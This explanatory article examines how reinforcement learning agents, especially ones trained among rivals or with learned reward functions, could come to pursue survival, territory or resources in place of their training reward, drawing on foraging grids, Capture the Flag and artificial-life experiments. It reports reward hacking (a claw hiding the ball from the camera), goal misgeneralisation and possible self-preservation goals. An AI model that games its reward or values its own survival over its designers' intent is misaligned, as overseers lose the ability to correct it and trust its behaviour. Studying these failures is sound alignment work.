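# How reinforcement learning agents trained among other agents could come to pursue survival and resources instead of their training reward

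## Rewards, objectives and training with other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical score. The designers choose that score, the *training reward*, to represent the task they care about, such as winning a game or emptying a warehouse shelf. The agent may earn plenty of reward while pursuing something else that merely coincided with reward during training, and people may not notice until circumstances change. Agents that train among competitors could come to pursue survival and resources in this way, because staying alive and holding resources coincide with reward in many competitive tasks.

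### A small foraging world

In a simple example, four agents share a grid of a hundred cells, where food grows slowly in a single patch near the middle. An agent loses one unit of energy with every step and gains ten from each item of food, so it has to eat about once every ten steps to survive. Each item eaten also earns one point of reward, and nothing else adds or subtracts reward, including death. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero, and it stays off the grid until the next run, or *episode*. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, so one can block another. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a similar running example, in which robots collect items from a grid, sometimes by working together, but do not starve.

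The *state* of this world consists of the positions and energy of all the agents and the locations of the food. At each step, every agent chooses an *action*: move one cell, eat, or wait. An agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and the network's adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, determine the policy.

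Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, an item of food eaten now counts as one point and an item eaten thirty steps from now counts as 0.21. Albrecht and colleagues also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends after any one step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 should act as if the episode had a one in twenty chance of ending after each step. The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

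An agent that maximises return may avoid risks to its survival even if its reward function contains no term for staying alive. If an agent eats one item, worth one point, every ten steps for as long as it lives, its value V just after a meal is γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …, or about 1.5 points for γ = 0.95 and 9.5 points for γ = 0.99. Suppose an extra item then appears some way off, with a probability p that a rival gets there first and the agent starves on the way back. Ignoring the delay and the extra energy, the trip yields (1 − p)(1 + V) on average, against V for staying put, so it is worth making whenever p is below 1/(1 + V). That threshold is about 40 per cent for γ = 0.95 and just under 10 per cent for γ = 0.99. Raising γ by 0.04 therefore cuts the risk the agent will accept to about a quarter of its previous level.

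### One record, several goals

A typical algorithm runs the agents through a batch of episodes, then adjusts their parameters to make actions that led to higher returns than expected more likely and other actions less likely. The reward determines the direction of these adjustments, but the reward function is part of the environment's code and is not copied into the network. If the designers deleted it after training, the agents would act as before.

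Suppose one agent has learned to play well. In the log, it walks to the patch, eats whatever ripens and blocks rivals that come near. The objective "eat food" explains this behavior. So does "stay alive", since the agents are always hungry and any item left for later goes to a rival. "Hold territory" also explains it, because an agent has to eat to go on holding anything. As long as training offers no gambles like the trip above, the same behavior can score best under all three objectives.

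The *training-compatible goals*, meaning all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, are far more numerous than that. They include the function that gives zero reward for everything, since it makes every behaviour optimal. *AGI safety from first principles*, a series of essays on the risks of advanced AI, makes a related criticism of utility functions, which is that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

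These goals can lead to different behaviour in new situations. If energy stops running down, an agent that pursues survival has no reason to eat, while one that pursues food keeps eating. If the food moves to a far corner, a territorial agent may keep guarding its empty territory until it starves. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

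Agents could also come to pursue things other than food, survival and territory. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people have predicted that powerful AI systems will pursue reward itself, a set of context-dependent habits reinforced by reward, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Supporters of each prediction can cite the same evidence, that an agent with the motivation they predict would score well in training. People also disagree about which algorithms produce agents that optimise reward, as the exchange in *when is reward ever the optimization target* shows.

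Some of the confusion here comes from using the word "reward" for different things. The training reward of the foraging world belongs to the environment. Some systems also have a *learned reward function*, an explicit function that designers store separately from the policy and that training or selection adjusts. For example, each forager could carry a short list of numbers that sets how many points it gets for food and for a nearby rival. It would learn its policy from those numbers, while a slower process altered the lists and kept the ones whose owners left the most offspring. The forager's learning is then the *inner loop*, the slower process is the *outer loop*, and *fitness* is whatever the outer loop selects for. Developers of language models do something comparable when they train a reward model on human feedback and then train the language model on its scores.

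A *learned objective* is whatever outcome a trained agent in fact steers towards. Unlike a learned reward function, it may not be written down anywhere for us to inspect. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) offer a stricter notion, which covers policies that consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They consider it an important open question how far networks without a built-in planner do this. A policy might also be a set of well-tuned habits with no representation of the outcome. *AGI safety from first principles* describes this as probable for AlphaStar, an agent that reached top-level play in the video game StarCraft II.

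### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

If the designers gave agents a point whenever food disappeared from the grid, assuming that only eating removes food, agents that can push items might learn to push food over the edge. The fault would lie in the reward, because the agents would be doing exactly what it rewarded. Ngo and colleagues describe a real example in which human supervisors rewarded a policy for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

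Even if the reward is again one point per item eaten, and eating is exactly what the designers want, an agent can still learn the goal of guarding the patch, because guarding and eating always went together in training. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when the goal is perfectly specified, and cites the CoinRun experiment, in which agents rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level.

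Guarding the patch would be a *proxy objective*, one that correlates with the training reward during training but can stop doing so later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, where it is underspecified. In the second case, the *training distribution*, the range of situations an agent meets in training and their frequencies, left more than one goal consistent with the reward. Both faults can occur in the same system.

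Incompetence is different from pursuing the wrong goal. A forager that blunders into walls on an unfamiliar grid has lost its skill, but its collisions are no reason to infer that its goal is wrong. More skill also doesn't correct a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a biased learned measure of which outcomes are good. Improving the agent's model of the world makes it plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes.

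The two faults correspond to failures of outer and inner alignment, terms introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the designers intend, and *inner alignment* means that the agent's learned objective matches the training objective. The paper reserves "inner alignment" for networks that run an internal search for good options, but the wider sense is more useful for agents whose internal workings nobody has examined.

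The word "goal" is also ambiguous because it can mean an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, or a *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. *AGI safety from first principles* applies this distinction to power, which an AI system might seek in either way. In the foraging world, the agent that turned down a risky trip to protect its future meals treated survival as a means. An experimenter could test whether survival has become a final goal by adding a cell that gives an agent fifty items at once and then kills it. Under γ = 0.99, the rest of the agent's life is worth 9.5 points, so an agent that wants food should step onto the cell, while an agent for which survival is a final goal should keep away. Without that cell, the two agents might never behave differently.

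### Training among other agents

The rivals in the foraging world are learning too. In *multi-agent training*, each agent has its own reward and tries to increase its return. To each agent, the rules of the world seem to keep changing because the other agents keep changing their policies. Designers can give all the agents a common reward, as in a team, or set them in direct opposition, as in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The foraging world is between these two cases. An agent earns no reward when a rival dies, but each death leaves more food for the survivors.

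*Self-play* is the simplest way to supply opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its usual sense, for an agent that plays against copies or past versions of itself. Game theorists also use it when the players only share a learning algorithm. On the grid, one network would control all four foragers and learn from the experience of each. The method suits games in which every player has the same role. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, started from random parameters and played forty-four million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Albrecht and colleagues reproduce results in which AlphaZero then lost 0.4 per cent of its games as white against Stockfish, a strong chess program.

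*Population training* keeps many policies at once. The designers create an initial set of policies, have them play one another, and measure how each one does. Then they modify the set and repeat the cycle for many generations. They may copy the parameters of a strong policy over those of a weak one, change some parameters at random, or train a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones. This creates two kinds of "death" that are easy to confuse. A forager that starves loses the rest of its episode, but its network learns from the loss and starts afresh in the next one, whereas a policy that the designers drop from the population is gone. The designers may also choose which policies to keep by something other than reward, such as how many rivals a forager outlasts.

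Opponents that improve turn training into a sequence of new problems, called an *autocurriculum*. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player learns to line the edge with stones, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the puzzle into Go. On the foraging grid, agents might first learn to walk straight to the patch. Once all four can do that, an agent does better by arriving early and blocking the way. When blocking becomes common, an agent does better by waiting until the one blocking the way grows weak with hunger.

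Agents trained against each other don't always keep improving. In games structured like rock-paper-scissors, they can cycle through the same strategies. If agents forget how to beat old strategies, those strategies can return, so successful self-play systems generally include older versions of the agents among the opponents. Limited resources can add further pressure. In Malthusian reinforcement learning, a method described by Leibo and colleagues, groups of agents grow in proportion to their success, so agents with a winning policy soon find themselves in a more crowded environment.

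The foragers' rivals help shape the training distribution. An agent alone on the grid would seldom face a blocked path or a contested meal. Among competitors it would face both constantly, and conduct that preserves its life and its hold on the patch would repeatedly lead to reward, even though the designers rewarded only food. *AGI safety from first principles* suggests that agents trained against one another on a small scale might learn a goal of outcompeting others that persists on a much larger scale. Such training could produce agents that pursue food, survival, control of the patch or success over rivals, and a log of good behaviour would not show which, because it fits all of these goals.

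## Agents whose reward function is itself learned

A log of behaviour is consistent with many goals, but a learned reward function is easier to interpret because anyone can inspect it and see what the outer loop has come to reward. An objective can also form inside a network without an explicit reward function, but with one, we can see in its values how a process that selects for one thing produces agents that pursue another.

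### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain why animals play and explore when nothing obvious rewards them for it. Their *optimal reward framework* starts with an agent A that has a fixed way of learning. It adds a set of reward functions the agent could learn from, a distribution P of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. For each candidate reward r, they draw an environment M from P, let the agent spend its life there learning to maximise r, and apply F to the resulting history h. The optimal reward is the one whose learner has the highest fitness on average:

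r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h is the lifetime of A in M under reward r

The agent receives only r, so it never optimises F itself. One candidate, the *fitness-based reward*, gives the agent reward exactly when its fitness goes up. Since the set includes this candidate, the best reward in the set can't do worse. When another reward does better, selection favours rewarding the agent for things other than fitness.

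In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put an agent on a 6 × 6 grid that walls divide into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating prevents hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going back to the water. The locations of food and water differ between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps.

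The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations. The best one gave −0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for neither. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized hungry agents for being thirsty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Under some other reward functions, the agent spent far less time thirsty but ate too seldom.

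So an outer loop that scored agents only on meals produced a reward function that also rewards drinking, which contributes to fitness only by helping the agent eat. This is probably because a thirst penalty gives the agent immediate feedback, whereas under a fitness-based reward it has to work out the value of a drink from meals that come many steps later.

Singh and colleagues did not test whether such an agent would go wrong if the world changed, but the four reward values suggest an answer. If the food vanished, the agent would keep returning to the water, because it loses 0.01 per step there instead of 0.05, while an agent with the fitness-based reward would have no reason to drink. If thirst stopped interfering with meals, however, the agent would do best to stay beside the food, because the 0.04 per step it saves by drinking is tiny compared with the reward for a meal. Whether a learned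 reward for a resource dominates the agent's behavior therefore depends on how large it is compared with the other rewards in the table.

The result doesn't seem to depend on searching a fixed list of candidates. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps the successful ones. On the same food-and-water task, this search found better reward functions using the same two variables, and slightly better ones when they could also use the agent's position. Adding irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little.

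Selection can also favour rewards that are much less directly connected to fitness. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues hid the food in two boxes and searched 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent 0.05 for an ordinary step but only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food arrived, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to use them. As with water, some reward functions overshot, producing agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

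### Why limited agents do better with a different reward

The largest gap between a fitness-based reward and the best one appeared in a world where the agent could not see its food from a distance. Singh and colleagues built a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Each time the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the agent sees it only when standing on the same square. The agent plans with a model of the world it learns as it goes, but the model wrongly treats the current view as the whole situation, so it cannot represent that the agent has just found a corridor empty.

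The reward had two adjustable weights:

r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so the second term rewards it for doing something it hasn't done lately. With the fitness-based reward (β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0), the agent ate 1.1 worms on average in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and the agent got stuck. An agent moving at random ate 60.5. The best reward the researchers found had weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, and its agent ate 408.7. Selection purely for eating worms thus produced a reward function that gave almost seven times as much reward for a long-neglected action as for eating.

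Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalised this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argue that when an agent has limited foresight, memory or modelling ability, its designer will often get more of what they want by giving it goals different from their own, contrary to the usual assumption that the two should match. Which goals work best depends on the limitation. They ran the hidden-worm world for 200,000 steps and added an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful agent ate 0.075 per step with the best reward, but fewer than two worms in the entire run with the designer's own reward.

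They then made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that doesn't plan at all acts at random, so its reward makes no difference. An agent that can plan eight steps ahead already behaves optimally under the designer's reward, because no situation in this world requires looking further. For agents between these extremes, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

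Another of their worlds had a dark room in which the agent could not tell two squares apart. Rewarded only for eating, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. With the best reward, which included a strong penalty for being where its model made errors, it walked the long way round and ate 0.090 per step, almost exactly the maximum possible. A designer who wanted worms eaten might not have thought of this learned aversion, although Sorg and colleagues supplied the measure of model error and the search found only its weight and sign.

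They also conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than its designer's, so the advantage of separate internal rewards should shrink as agents become more capable. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. They held that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best by simply maximising its expected number of descendants, and that caring about food and sex for their own sake has evolutionary value only because real creatures lack that understanding.

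This is a reason to doubt that stronger agents will need proxy rewards as much as a forgetful forager does. But the conjecture is only about which reward an outer loop would choose for an agent that is already strong. An agent that acquired its reward function while it was weak and became capable later could still have proxy rewards, because the reward function changes only if the outer loop keeps running.

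Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that designers can add certain *shaping rewards* without changing which policies are optimal. Wiewiora showed that adding these rewards is equivalent to giving the agent different initial value estimates, whose effect eventually disappears as the agent learns. The rewards in these experiments have a lasting effect. Singh and colleagues point out that this is part of why they work, since an agent whose interest in boxes faded would have stopped opening them before the food arrived. Such a reward can change what the agent pursues over the long term.

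### Capture the Flag

None of those agents had rivals. The best-known example of a learned reward in a competitive setting is an agent that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). Two teams of two play on a randomly generated map. Players pick up the other team's flag by touching it and score by carrying it to their own base while their own flag is there. They can also *tag* opponents, which makes them drop any flag they hold and returns them to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

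The researchers wanted agents that win, but winning is a poor teacher. An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a match and learns the result only at the end. They used γ = 0.99 at fifteen steps a second, so a point that arrives one minute later counts for about 0.0001 of a point now. During a match, however, the game registers thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent p had a table w_p that assigned a reward to each event, and the outer loop adjusted the table. The two loops had separate objectives:

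J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w_p(ρ_p,ₜ) ]

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | π) = E[ P(the team of agent p wins) ]

In the first formula, ρ_p,ₜ is the event that agent p registers at step t, and the inner loop trains the policy π_p to maximise the discounted sum of table rewards. In the second, φ_p stands for settings such as the learning rate, and π for the policies of the whole population. Both formulas average over maps, teammates and opponents. The table affects the chance of winning only through the policy that the inner loop learns from it. This is the optimal reward framework with winning as fitness, except that a table's value also depends on the other agents in the population.

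The outer loop used *population based training*. Thirty agents started with different reward tables and settings and played thousands of matches in parallel, mostly against agents of similar skill. The inner loop trained each policy on its own agent's rewards. At intervals, the system compared two agents, using ratings from past matches to estimate how often a team of one would beat a team of the other. If the estimate was below 70 per cent, the losing agent copied the better agent's policy, reward table and settings. Each copied number then had a 5 per cent chance of going up or down by 20 per cent. The agent then played 1,000 games before it could be changed again, so that its policy had time to adapt. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

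Jaderberg and colleagues tested versions of their system with parts removed. An agent that played against itself and received only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss learned nothing. They did not try that reward inside the population, so the result applies only to this baseline, but it explains why designers use proxies. The same agent did learn when it received Quake's default points for game events, though its performance levelled off below that of strong human players.

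Two versions of the system differed only in whether the agents used the default points or learned tables, so comparing them is the fairest test of the learned reward. In a match without opponents, a variant neither version had trained on, two agents with default points fetched an average of 14 flags, and two with learned tables fetched 23. Adding a network that works on two timescales raised the average to 37. A chart in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's summary of the version published in *Science*, shows the complete agent overtaking strong human players after roughly 180,000 games. Quick reactions do not fully explain this result, because agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second still lost to strong humans only 21 per cent of the time.

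### The penalty for being tagged

Being tagged is the closest thing to dying in this game. The default points attach no cost to it, but every agent with a learned table started out with a penalty for it:

| Event | Starting sign in the learned table | Quake default points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is tagged while holding the flag | − | 0 |
| Agent is tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
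| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

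These agents were penalized for being tagged because the designers chose that penalty, not because competition taught them to protect themselves. The designers decided whether each event had a positive or negative sign, and its starting value was that sign multiplied by a random number between 0.1 and 10. After that, the outer loop only multiplied values by 0.8 or 1.2, which can't turn a penalty into a reward or bring it to zero.

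Training could still change the size of the penalty for being tagged. Eleven successive cuts would shrink a penalty of 1 to less than 0.1, and selection could also favour agents that happened to start with a mild one. If the penalty had grown relative to the other rewards, that would be some evidence that competition favours self-preservation as a separate concern. Jaderberg and colleagues report how three of the thirteen values changed. The reward for picking up the flag started large and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Neither value for being tagged is among the three, and the 2019 summary also charts only some of the internal rewards, so this evidence doesn't show whether self-preservation gained or lost weight.

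Even a figure for it would need careful interpretation, because an agent that imitates a better player copies both its policy and its reward table. A table can therefore spread because it happened to come with a good policy. The three reported trends have the same problem, although the agents did defend their own base more often late in training, as one would expect if a bigger penalty for enemy captures was affecting their behavior.

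Agents on default points also have a reason to avoid being tagged, because a tagged player loses time and possibly the flag. Counting how often each kind of agent gets tagged would therefore not show whether self-preservation is a means or an end. A better test would use situations in which being tagged helps. A tagged player reappears at its own base, which is useful if an opponent is about to take the flag there. An agent that cares only about captures should sometimes let itself be tagged in that situation, while one with a heavy penalty for being tagged should still avoid it. This test would measure what the agents pursue, but not what their tables contain.

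In its summary, DeepMind describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won. That is true of the outer loop, but the inner loop learned from thirteen signals that people had already classed as good or bad. A fairer test of whether competition leads to self-preservation would start the reward for every signal at zero and let it become positive or negative. This would be closer to simulated populations that evolve their own rewards for food and safety.

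### Selecting rewards for the good of the group

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) let the signs change and also changed what the outer loop selected for. It used two games in which five agents collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from an aquifer, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when there are fewer apples nearby, so greedy picking ruins the orchard for everyone. Agents can also tag one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

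Each agent's total reward was its own apple score plus an internal reward, which a very small neural network computed from how much every player had earned recently. Mutation raised or lowered the network's weights by 0.1, so a weight could change sign. Agents could therefore evolve so that other players' success increased their internal reward, decreased it, or had no effect on it.

With no internal reward, a population of fifty agents had a group score of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what agents get in Harvest by picking as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own reward network, and selecting it on that agent's own score, made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Wang and colleagues explain that reward networks tend to evolve to be selfish under these conditions.

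They then split the agents into two populations, one of policies and one of reward networks. Policies still competed on individual score. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, which the outer loop evaluated by the group's total score. The agents learned to cooperate in both games and did about as well as earlier agents designed by hand to dislike inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved network came close to simply rewarding an agent when others did well. The Harvest network was more complicated, with large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from taking too much.

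Individual reward networks could also produce cooperation, but only when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another. Matching agents this way without reward networks did not produce cooperation.

The learned rewards changed with whose success the outer loop counted and who played with whom, while the apples, the rivals and the opportunities to tag stayed the same. This matters for predictions that competition will make agents value their own survival and resources, because agents can compete within an episode while the outer loop selects their rewards for something else. The result is limited because every agent could see exactly how much the others had earned, which is rarely possible outside a simulation, and because the apple score always remained part of each agent's reward. That score also included the loss from being tagged, so these games cannot show whether agents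 would otherwise have evolved an aversion to it.

### Rewards written by language models

Recent systems use the same two loops for practical engineering, often with a language model proposing the rewards. In *R²E* (2026), a language model generates reward functions, the inner loop trains a policy on each, and the system keeps the five best reward functions to develop new ones from. It ranks them by how well their policies perform on the real task, a measure that the inner loop never observes or optimises directly. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. There, a language model combines and mutates short Python programs that assign the reward.

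The outer loop can also be a reinforcement learner. *InterReal* (2026) trains controllers to imitate how people handle objects. A second agent sets the weights of the reward terms and is rewarded when the controllers follow the demonstrated movements more closely. These methods address robot control, imitation and similar tasks, not contests between learning agents, so they offer little direct evidence about survival or rivalry. But they make learned rewards more expressive than a table of thirteen numbers. A program can reward almost anything the designers let it measure, though people can still read the program.

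Designers usually check a learned reward by testing the resulting agents on tasks that the outer loop did not use. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) reports this check for a model that proposes rewards for household tasks in a text-based world and for mathematics problems. Performance on the validation tasks that guided the outer loop and on separate test tasks rose together, which is good evidence that the model had not merely fitted its rewards to the validation set. But the test tasks came from the same benchmarks, so a reward function would pass this check just as easily if it also rewarded something that accompanied success in every task, as drinking accompanied eating on the 6 × 6 grid.

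## Simulated populations that evolve rewards for food and safety

The outer loops described so far selected for a score that people chose, such as worms eaten or matches won. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies evolution by simulating it, often use no such score. Their agents starve or are killed by predators, and they reproduce when they have spare energy, so an inherited reward function spreads if the agents that carry it leave more offspring than their neighbours. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) uses survival to define success, arguing that a permanent objective chosen by the modeller may not suit new conditions.

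### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, built an early world of this kind, a grid with food, predators and places to hide. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent could see and its internal state, and produced a number for how good the situation was. Its weights came from the agent's parents, with mutations, and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves. It also started from inherited weights, but learning changed them. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one, and the difference served as its reward:

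rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here E is the evaluation network and xₜ is what the agent senses at step t. E is therefore a learned reward function, and births and deaths adjust it in an outer loop.

In *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report that, of these populations, those that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original study left out many of its settings and included no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps with both processes, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone, the same order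 as before. Agents that wandered at random lasted 864 steps, so evolution alone gave no benefit over this short period.

Ackley and Littman also studied how the inherited goals changed over much longer runs. In early generations, the genes that made being near food rewarding hardly varied between agents, while the genes for initial behaviour varied a lot. Later the pattern reversed. Agents approached food from birth, so they no longer needed to learn to, and the genes for valuing food began to drift. The researchers also described a related effect, *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour protects a badly adapted learning system from selection.

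This limits how much we can learn about an agent from its explicit reward function. Someone inspecting the evaluation network of a late-generation agent might find no preference for food, even though the agent had walked towards food all its life. The faulty evaluations would start to matter if the world changed and agents had to relearn how to feed themselves.

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) pointed out that Ackley and Littman had made it easy for an inherited reward to represent fitness accurately, because their evaluation network received the agent's health and energy directly. Batali and Grundy's own agents had a harder problem. They never received any information about fitness and learned only from an inherited network that evaluated each state they entered. Each agent lived alone in one of three worlds with sixteen numbered states, where entering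 a state added 1, 0 or −1 to fitness. Batali and Grundy selected parents using an explicit fitness function instead of simulating births and deaths. After 200 generations, the correlation between the network's evaluations and fitness was about 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7 in the three worlds.

Some of the errors were useful. In the world with the highest correlation, every fourth state starting from 0 was good, every fourth state starting from 1 was harmful, and the others were neutral. One evolved network rewarded seven of the eight even-numbered states and none of the odd ones. This is a simple rule for a network that receives the state's number in binary, because the last digit shows whether the number is even. The network overvalued three neutral states, but this helped the agent in state 12. From there it could reach harmful state 13 but no good state, and it learned to go to neutral state 14 because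 the network overvalued it.

Batali and Grundy also tried preventing agents from inheriting behaviour. In one design, where agents choose actions by predicting each action's reward, the inherited judgements then became more accurate. This fits the idea of shielding, since agents that have to learn everything depend more on a good reward.

### Evolving an appetite

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, used the same arrangement. Their agents inherit a reward function, but every newborn starts with a random policy network and has to learn its behaviour by reinforcement learning within its own lifetime. The agents push themselves around a walled arena and eat food by touching it. At each step, an agent's energy changes by

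Δe = n − 0.00002·|a| − 0.001

where n is the number of items it has just eaten and |a| is the force of its movement. One item therefore lasts an agent 1,000 steps if it sits still, but only about 300 if it moves at full force.

An agent's chance of dying at each step rises with age and as its energy runs low. Its chance of having a child rises with its energy. A parent gives 40 per cent of its energy to its child, which appears nearby if there is room. The agents had little energy to spare, and when the researchers doubled the energy needed to move, all ten test populations died out.

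The child also inherits two numbers, w_food and w_act, with random mutations. These determine its reward:

r = w_food·n + 0.01·w_act·|a|

Both numbers started close to zero in the fifty founding agents. The researchers ran the simulation five times, each for about ten million steps (300 to 400 generations).

The populations evolved a reward for eating, although nobody scored them on it. The food weight became positive in all five runs and usually exceeded 4. This is good evidence of selection, because mutation alone would have scattered the weights in all directions.

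The movement weight is more surprising. If the reward function tracked energy exactly, its movement weight would be −0.002 for each unit of food weight, barely below zero. The weight did become slightly negative in three runs, but in the other two it became strongly positive, so agents earned reward for burning energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the positive weight gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it can make experienced foragers wasteful. The novelty reward in the hidden-worm world similarly made up for a weakness in the learner.

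How strongly the rewards evolved depended on how hard it was to get food. With the same food supply in a smaller arena, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and the food weight rarely became large. Almost no reward evolved when food always grew around the centre of the arena. In a larger arena, the food weight was again consistently positive, and the movement weight was slightly lower than in the original arena. When the food moved to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the weak rewards to selection having little effect when food is easy to find, presumably because even agents that get little reward from food eat enough to reproduce.

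Selection was also much less precise for rewards that mattered less. When the researchers added a poor food worth only 0.2 units of energy, its reward weight varied from negative to positive, although eating it always improved an agent's energy balance. A dislike of poor food may have left agents free to look for better food. When the researchers added a poisonous food that reduced energy, agents in most runs evolved a *positive* reward for eating it. The arena could hold three times as much normal food as poison, so agents could survive despite eating the poison.

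### Predators, herds and pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that eat the other agents by touching them, and let both species evolve. The reward function now had four weights: for eating, for movement, for the closeness of the nearest visible prey, and for the closeness of the nearest visible predator. A negative weight on predator closeness acts like fear, because seeing a predator lowers an agent's reward before any attack. An agent that is eaten cannot learn from the attack, so inheriting this fear helps it survive.

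In three of the five runs under default conditions, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, but in the other two, most evolved a positive one. Prey in those two runs also had a strong positive reward for seeing other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups reduced the need for each animal to escape on its own.

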